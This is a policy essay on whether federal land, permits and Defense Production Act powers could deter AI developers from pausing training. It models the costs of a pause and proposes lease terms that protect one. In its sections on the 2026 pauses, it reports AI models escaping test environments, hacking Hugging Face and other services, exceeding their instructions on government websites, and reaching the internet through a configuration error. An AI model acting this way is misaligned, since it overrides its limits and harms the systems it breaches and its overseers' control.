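The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company work for the government. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. He chose the supply chain designation instead. Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats conflict, because using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

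The act's best-known power lets the president require companies to fill national defense orders before other orders. If a developer paused training but still sold access to its existing models, the Pentagon could probably make it serve the military before its other customers. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, so a data center owner with idle chips might have to rent them to the military.

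The Defense Production Act also lets the government collect information and fund production, but neither power would force a developer to resume training. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. It supports loans and purchases that expand production, which is why OpenAI mentioned it when asking for federal help in 2025.

It is much less clear whether the president could order a developer to train a new model. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders normally let a company refuse an order for a product or service it doesn't supply. A company that had stopped training could argue that it no longer supplied new models. The government might answer that building new models had been the company's main business until recently. A company can also normally refuse a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale, so Anthropic could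 have argued that its limits on use were part of those terms.

Even a valid order would be hard to enforce. Training a frontier model involves many choices about data, methods and testing, and a government official couldn't easily tell whether reluctant researchers were doing their best. An order for a fixed amount of computing would be easier to check.

The act doesn't let the president seize a company or its data centers. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 without relying on that power, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Judge Lin cited the same case for the rule that a president's order needs a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress.

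### Why redirection is harder than withdrawal

The government can withdraw support with one decision, but to redirect that support it also needs a rival developer that can use it. Redirecting was easy with some software. About 100 Treasury engineers who had been using Anthropic's products for coding moved to tools from OpenAI and Google and began testing xAI's Grok, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to work with several models, so it could remove Claude and keep the chatbot. NASA, however, had two chatbots based on Claude, and it was unclear whether other models could replace Claude immediately.

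Land would take much longer to reassign. If the Army revoked a lease, section 2667 would normally require it to choose the next lessee competitively. The secretary could skip the competition by determining that a direct award served the public interest and that a competition was impossible or incompatible with that interest. Officials would still have to complete an environmental review before signing the new lease. The base could lose its backup power in the meantime.

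A rival AI developer still might not get the computing. The new lessee could rent the data center's computing to anyone, and the previous lessee might still own the chips. If the previous lessee removed them, the new lessee would have to buy replacements, which are a large part of a data center's cost. Even if the chips stayed, they might not suit the rival. Google, for example, trains its models mainly on chips it designed itself, so a data center with Nvidia chips would be less useful to Google than to OpenAI.

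The government can't transfer some kinds of support to another developer. A wetlands permit applies to a particular site, so canceling it wouldn't help a competitor building in another state. Ending one developer's Genesis MOU wouldn't free anything for the others, because the agreements aren't exclusive and OpenAI, Google and xAI already have their own.

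## What happened when developers paused training or gave up capacity?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, and neither appears to have lost federal support as a result. There is no sign that the government moved support from either company to a rival. Microsoft took over space in Texas that OpenAI had turned down, but that was a private deal made months before the pauses. The pauses are weak evidence of what would follow a long halt, because they lasted weeks, covered only some of the training and left the companies' products on sale.

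### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused part of its training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

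The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. It usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and other data. OpenAI considered reinforcement learning on frontier models one of its riskiest activities, because a capable model may have access to tools and networks during training.

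OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. OpenAI's two posts do not give exact dates for the two-week pause, but an Associated Press story reports that it began in July (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*).

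On August 7, OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step, a level of ability that its internal safety policy calls "Critical". Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI delayed the model's release and some of its development while strengthening its safeguards.

The delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting the large run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the longest part of the pause delayed a later product. OpenAI had trained Astra itself in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

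OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense, and OpenAI estimates that it uses computing equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored.

### OpenAI's September pause

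OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Counting back 11 days gives September 20, but the Associated Press reported that the decision came just hours after OpenAI made a disclosure on Friday, September 25. OpenAI may have stopped the affected work first and widened the pause later.

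The Friday disclosure was about government websites. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education and posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. The agencies found no exposure of non-public information.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before training restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

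OpenAI said it expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. On October 22, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's pauses

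Anthropic paused less of its reinforcement learning. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic described its response on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

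For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practices tasks, to train unreleased models. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Outside testing had also resumed, and Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan (2026).

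Anthropic later disclosed a longer delay when it filed to go public. It had postponed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of its intellectual property and model weights. It warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected to fall behind.

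| Developer | What it paused | Length | When it resumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks | By August 18 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than two weeks | August 28 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | 11 days | October 1 | The Tribune |
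| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Mostly by September 1 | Axios |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new frontier model | More than a month | Not known | Hindustan Times |

### What the government said and did

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the Trump administration had already asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 by giving it first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Stan reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

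The request grew out of talks about cybersecurity with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It applied to a release and did not affect training, but it shows that officials were willing to accept a commercial delay from a leading developer when they thought a model was dangerous. Michael Kratsios, who runs one of the two offices, also coordinates other agencies' work on the Genesis Mission, so at least one official with influence over federal support had a part in asking for the delay.

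The White House reacted mildly when OpenAI delayed Astra in August. An official said only that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the end of the month, the administration had worked out the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests for AI companies.

Trump was more hostile to slowing down in general. In late September, days after agreeing with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He did not threaten OpenAI, whose pause was already public, or any other company that had paused. He probably meant that the government would not impose a slowdown, not that it would punish companies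 that chose one. Still, an official deciding between two projects could take his remarks as a hint about which developers the president prefers.

#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed with two days left in the company's training pause, according to OpenAI's dates. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic.

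The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
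- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

In OpenAI's case, the accord's first layer would have covered a research model that unexpectedly reached the internet. The second would have required someone to confirm that the company had fixed the configuration error. A developer might well need to pause training to do that work, so the accord is compatible with the kind of pause OpenAI and Anthropic made.

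The accord's terms cover controls, audits and regular meetings to set standards. None of them offers land, permits or money in return for signing, or requires a company to keep training. The accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open turning its steps into law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

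At the same event, Trump described AI as a contest with a single winner, referring mainly to China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS. The signing suggests that he did not yet see a brief pause by an American developer as losing that contest, since he included one such developer while its training was stopped.

### Did either company lose support?

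From October to early December 2026, no federal agency is known to have withdrawn land, permits, power or money because a developer had paused, or to have given any of these to a rival. This finding is based on news coverage and on announcements by agencies and companies, not on a systematic check of federal awards.

OpenAI's known dealings with the government continued. The White House announced OpenAI's pledge to Genesis a week after training resumed, and federal officials kept reviewing permits for the Ohio campus that the company plans to rent. The summer pause didn't put off the campus's landlord either. OpenAI signed up in August and described the pause and the project in the same newsletter. The partners expect the campus to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, and OpenAI promised a $40 million community fund and up to $84 million in credits for Ohio students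 to use its coding tool.

Investors did not abandon OpenAI either. On September 29, with training still paused, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Its access to funding matters because its landlords need it to pay rent for decades.

Anthropic's case is harder to interpret because its dispute with the Defense Department began months before the pause and was still in the courts. The company nevertheless kept its place in Genesis.

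This evidence is weaker than it looks, mostly because the pauses were short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Army gave bidders about two months to submit proposals for its nine bases, and officials don't expect to finish reviewing the Ohio permits until late January 2027. An official who wanted to punish OpenAI by rejecting an application would probably have had no decision to make before training restarted.

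The government also had few reasons to act. Users could still buy ChatGPT and Claude, agencies could keep using the models they relied on, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs throughout the summer pause. Both companies presented their pauses as temporary security work. An official who cared only about American leadership in AI could have seen the pauses as repairs that would help the companies stay ahead.

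The test is weaker still because the two companies' summer pauses overlapped. Moving support from OpenAI to Anthropic, or the reverse, would have made little sense while both were holding back training. Google, Meta and xAI were other possible recipients, but OpenAI holds few federal awards in its own name that the government could have given them.

If OpenAI had lost support in the fall, it would also have been hard to tell why, because officials could have been reacting to its agents' misbehavior on two federal agencies' websites rather than to the pause. That may be the biggest practical problem with using safety pauses to test whether support depends on scaling, since a developer that pauses has usually just had an embarrassing failure.

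### Abilene and the companies waiting for space

Microsoft took over the planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026, after Oracle and OpenAI dropped it. This is the clearest example of a competitor taking over capacity from a frontier developer. OpenAI didn't shrink its total plans, and five months later it signed for several times as much capacity in Ohio.

A private builder re-let the site, and no federal agency is reported to have had a say in it. The expansion was still a plan, so OpenAI did not lose a data center it was using. The case shows that in early 2026 a large site with power could attract another buyer within weeks. It is weaker evidence of how easily a landlord could replace a tenant in a finished building full of chips that the tenant, or a company like Oracle, had chosen for its own purposes.

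Competitors also rent computing to each other when no one has paused training. Google, for example, rents it to Anthropic, although Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. If a developer stopped training for a long time and wanted to rent out its spare chips, a rival would be a natural customer, because few other companies could use tens of thousands of connected chips at once.

### What a two-week pause costs

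Whether a developer would want to rent out its chips depends on what it costs to leave them idle. Suppose a developer controls a 1 GW campus and uses half of it for training and half for serving users. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The campus costs $8.5 billion a year, as Epoch AI estimates, spread evenly over the year and including electricity.
- The developer stops all training for 14 days and keeps paying for the whole campus.
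- The training chips can also run finished models.
- Users want 20% more computing than the serving half can provide, which comes to 100 MW.

The cost of the idle capacity is then

idle cost = annual cost × (days / 365) × idle share of the campus

If all 500 MW of training capacity stood idle for two weeks, the cost would be $8.5 billion × (14 / 365) × 0.5, or about $163 million. That is more than ten times the highest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Turning the chips off would save only about $10 million in electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour.

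Inference could use 100 MW, one-fifth of the idle capacity, which would lower the idle cost to about $130 million. The saving would be somewhat smaller in practice, because engineers need time to move models onto the training chips and switch back afterward. If that took four of the 14 days, the cost would be about $140 million.

The assumption about demand matters most. A developer that limits customers' usage because it is short of chips could lift those limits during a pause and fill much more of the idle half. A developer with weak demand could fill very little, and cutting prices to attract more use might cost it revenue from customers who would have paid full price.

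A partial pause, like OpenAI's in the summer, would cost less. If the developer stopped only half of its training, that would free up 250 MW. Users would take 100 MW of that, and leaving the other 150 MW idle would cost about $49 million over two weeks.

The table shows how the cost grows with the length of the pause, leaving out the time needed to switch.

| Training capacity that inference absorbs | 11 days | 14 days | Six months |
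|---|---|---|---|
| None | $128 million | $163 million | $2.1 billion |
| 100 MW | $102 million | $130 million | $1.7 billion |
| 250 MW | $64 million | $82 million | $1.1 billion |

For a pause of 11 or 14 days, finding an outside customer for the chips would hardly be worth the trouble. The customer would have to agree on a contract, move its data and leave almost immediately, because the developer would want the chips back as soon as it had fixed its safety problem.

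In a six-month pause, by contrast, the developer could recover about $1.4 billion of the $1.7 billion by renting out, at cost for five months, the 400 MW that its own users didn't need. Its lease would have to allow this, and it couldn't resume training at full scale until the rental contract ended. The landlord would have no reason to look for a new tenant while the developer kept paying rent, so the developer would decide whether to let a rival use the chips.

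## Would the prospect of losing support deter a developer from pausing?

The prospect of losing government support would probably deter a developer from pausing only if it was already close to undecided. Falling behind competitors would be a much bigger loss, and it is the reason developers give for not wanting to pause alone. Support could matter more if officials openly threatened a company that paused, or if the company feared losing the government's goodwill altogether.

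### The argument, step by step

Someone who thinks that support deters pauses could argue as follows:

1. Government support makes it cheaper or faster to build the data centers that larger models need.
2. A developer that pauses puts its support at risk.
3. Rivals get what the developer loses, so it falls further behind.
4. A careful developer that would otherwise pause therefore keeps training.

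Support makes scaling cheaper or faster, but a developer that rents its data centers gets only the share of the benefit that its landlord passes on. Google and Meta own many of their data centers, so they would keep more of it.

It is less clear that a pause puts support at risk. No federal program requires anyone to train frontier models, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic lost support over their pauses in 2026. But a developer's decision depends on how its executives expect officials to react. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for a slowdown, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Executives who remember how the administration treated Anthropic in the dispute over military use might fear something similar after a pause.

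Rivals usually wouldn't receive the support a pausing developer lost, since most of it is hard to redirect. They would gain mainly by continuing to train during the pause, whatever the government did about the developer's support.

Even if a pause put government support at risk, a careful developer would keep training only if the expected loss outweighed its reasons for pausing.

### A simple model

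Five quantities describe the decision:

- *B* is what the pause is worth to the developer, for example because it makes an accident or a lawsuit less likely.
- *M* is what the pause costs in the market, including lost customers and idle chips.
- *S* is the value of the government support at stake.
- *r* is the share of *S* that reaches the developer and not its landlord or power supplier.
- *q* is the chance that pausing forfeits the support.

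If its support were safe, the developer would pause whenever *B* was greater than *M*. If pausing puts the support at risk, the developer also expects to lose *q* × *r* × *S*. The threat therefore changes its decision only when

*M* < *B* < *M* + *qrS*

Suppose a pause of a few weeks would cost the developer $1 billion in the market. Suppose also that the support is worth $2 billion, that half of it reaches the developer, and that pausing carries a 5% chance of losing it. The expected loss of support is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $50 million, which raises the expected cost of pausing to $1.05 billion. The threat would therefore deter only a developer that valued the pause at between $1 billion and $1.05 billion from pausing.

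These numbers are only illustrative. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so $1 billion is about a week and a half of its revenue.

With *S* still at $2 billion, the threat adds this much to the cost of pausing:

| Chance of losing the support (*q*) | A quarter reaches the developer (*r* = 25%) | Half reaches it (*r* = 50%) | All of it reaches it (*r* = 100%) |
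|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $500 million | $1 billion |

Based on what happened in 2026, the upper rows look more realistic for a pause of a few weeks. A lower row might fit a year-long pause better, because officials would have more time and more reason to act.

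The table also shows how rarely the threat would change the developer's decision. If *B* is equally likely to be anywhere between $500 million and $3 billion, there is a 2% chance that it falls within the $50 million range where the threat matters. If the developer owned its data centers and thought it had a 50% chance of losing the support, the range would be $1 billion wide and the chance would rise to 40%.

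The model does not include the harm from a rival receiving the lost support. Suppose forfeited support has a 20% chance of going to a rival, and that this would cost the pausing developer another $1 billion. The expected loss rises from $50 million to $60 million, still small compared with *M*.

#### Larger costs on both sides

Private contracts can make pausing expensive regardless of government policy. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor formerly known as xAI, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. That comes to about $4.3 billion over six weeks. If a six-week pause left a tenth of that capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $430 million, more than eight times the expected loss of support in the example.

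Losing the government's goodwill could also cost a developer more than losing help with data centers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it could lose material revenue because of Trump's February order and the Pentagon's designation. It also said that export restrictions in June had led it to disable two models for all customers, and that similar actions could recur. If a developer had a 5% chance of losing $5 billion of its own business this way, the expected loss would be $250 million. However, none of the actions Anthropic listed was a response to a pause, so its warning is better evidence of how much official hostility can cost than of what would provoke it.

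A developer may also have too little reason to pause even if pausing would not threaten its support. Suppose a pause would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The pause would be worth $1 billion to society, but if the developer expected to pay only 30% of the damage, *B* would be $300 million. If *M* were $1 billion, the developer would keep training.

Legal liability can narrow that gap. In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei opposed any weakening of tort liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. But he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the incentives don't line up.

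### What developers say about pausing alone

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was competition. If a responsible developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy text in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's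 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which the company kept in the July version. In the model's terms, Anthropic was worried about *M*.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to reduce that cost. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to slow down together so that safety work could keep up, but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training". It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that this commitment binds only Anthropic, while the other two proposals would also bind its competitors.

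Coordination could affect the decision far more than protecting support would. If competitors also slowed down, *M* might fall from $1 billion to $200 million, and a developer that valued a pause at $300 million would then pause. Removing a $50 million threat to its support would not be enough alone to make that developer pause.

Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination "will require government support", but he meant mediation or antitrust exemptions, not land or loans. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all agreed that the pace needed to slow, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators and didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but wanted room for both closed and open-source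 models.

None of these executives mentioned federal land, permits or power as a reason to keep training. They might have left this out because it would be embarrassing to admit that government favors affect safety decisions, but they did admit that competition affects them, which is also embarrassing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, even Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, blames a race for market share and investors' money, and argues that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

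Anthropic has since shown that a developer will sometimes delay training on its own despite the market cost. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's filing for its stock market listing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, to mean that it wouldn't slow down by itself, apart from taking in evaluators. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pre-training of its latest model by at least six weeks, until January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He said that no particular incident had caused the decision, and he called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

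Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could afford a delay more easily than a developer that needed revenue from its next model to cover its expenses.

### Could the terms of support protect a pause?

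The debate about slowing down has focused mostly on safety tests and antitrust law, and little on the terms of federal leases and loans. Agencies could use those terms to make pausing less risky for a developer.

#### A clause for safety pauses

An agency that leases out land or lends money could promise not to treat a safety pause as a reason to end the deal. It would need conditions to prevent abuse, such as these:

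- The developer tells the agency in writing why it is pausing and what it has to fix before it resumes.
- An outside evaluator confirms that there is a real safety problem.
- The lessee or borrower keeps paying and meets its other duties, such as providing backup power to an Army base.
- The protection ends after six months unless the evaluator supports an extension.

Loan terms could also allow looser financial tests during the pause. In the earlier loan example, the data center owner collects $500 million in annual rent, must maintain a coverage ratio of 1.3, and could cut its tenant's rent by only 5%. If the lender accepted a ratio of 1.1 during a documented pause, the owner could cut the rent by 15%. The lender would have a smaller cushion if the tenant never recovered, so a federal lender would move some of the cost of the pause to taxpayers.

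In the model, the clause lowers *q*, and a cut from 5% to 1% would reduce the expected loss of support from $50 million to $10 million. The gain is small because a pause wouldn't normally breach existing leases and loans. A pause is more likely to hurt a developer when officials choose the next lessee, and a clause in an existing lease doesn't govern that choice. To prevent that, the agency would have to promise in its requests for proposals to disregard documented pauses.

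Officials would also have to know that the pause was real. The New Indian Express points out that a data center training a model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An evaluator with access to the developer's systems could check, but an Army officer managing a lease probably couldn't.

The clause should cover only decisions that each developer makes separately. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a restriction on output, and that agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output are illegal whatever the motive. The law firm thinks companies are at less legal risk if they cooperate on safety research and each set their own timelines. A developer that paused on its own would bear most of the market cost, since its competitors could carry on.

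#### Support that depends on outside audits

An agency could also make support depend on outside safety audits, so that it encouraged a pause instead of slightly discouraging one as it does today. A developer that kept training after an audit found serious problems could lose its support. With *S* at $2 billion, *r* at 50% and a 50% chance of losing the support, continuing would cost the developer an expected $500 million, so it would pause whenever *B* was greater than $500 million instead of $1 billion.

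The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to use outside auditors. Amodei wants mandatory testing by agencies or by organizations the agencies license. But most lessees of federal land are infrastructure companies, so the lease would have to extend the audit requirement to any developer that later rented the computing for training.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that large companies can easily absorb the cost of audits but startups can't. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would equal 20% of revenue for a company that earned $50 million and about 0.03% for one that earned $30 billion. The government could address this by requiring audits only for very large training runs, which few startups attempt.

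Critics also doubt that the auditors are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An agency could reduce these conflicts of interest by licensing several auditors, assigning them to companies at random and paying them from a common fund.

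#### The same terms for every developer

Offering government support on equal terms would protect a developer that paused, without anyone having to decide whether the pause was genuine. If every eligible project got faster permits under a published rule, officials couldn't take them from a developer that paused and give them to its rival. The federal tax write-off for equipment already works this way.

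Land is harder to offer on equal terms, because there is only one Savannah River site and someone has to choose who gets it. Equal terms would also give a careless developer as much support as a careful one, which audits could avoid. It would probably work best to use equal terms for permits and grid connections, and audits for scarce land and large loans.

Agencies could adopt much of this themselves, but a later administration could drop it just as easily. A law would last longer. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. To pass a law, they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

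### Favoritism and competition with China

A protected pause requires someone to decide what counts as a safety pause. Officials could accept the explanation of a company the president likes and dismiss a rival's. A developer that had run out of money for training could also claim to be pausing for safety to keep its lease. An outside evaluator would limit both problems, but officials would still influence the outcome if they could choose the evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random and publishing the decisions would help limit that influence, and a developer could then compare its treatment with its competitors'.

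Protecting pauses might also help China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week pause by all of them would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. A pause by only one of them would shorten the country's lead much less, because another American developer would probably be only a few months behind it. The objection is therefore strongest against terms that would lead all the large developers to pause at once.

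Amodei accepts that losing to China would be dangerous, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. For example, Amodei supports bills to tighten controls on chips.

The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls would be enough. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In one version, the leader pauses while the other player speeds up to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the trailing player from doing this, but having fewer chips does not. If that is right, telling Beijing more about incidents like the Hugging Face attack might do more to make American pauses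 safe than restricting China's chips would.

In the same model, agreement becomes less likely as the winner's advantage grows. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China led. An official who believes that has little reason to protect even a short pause, but one who expects the lead to change hands several times could accept a six-month limit.
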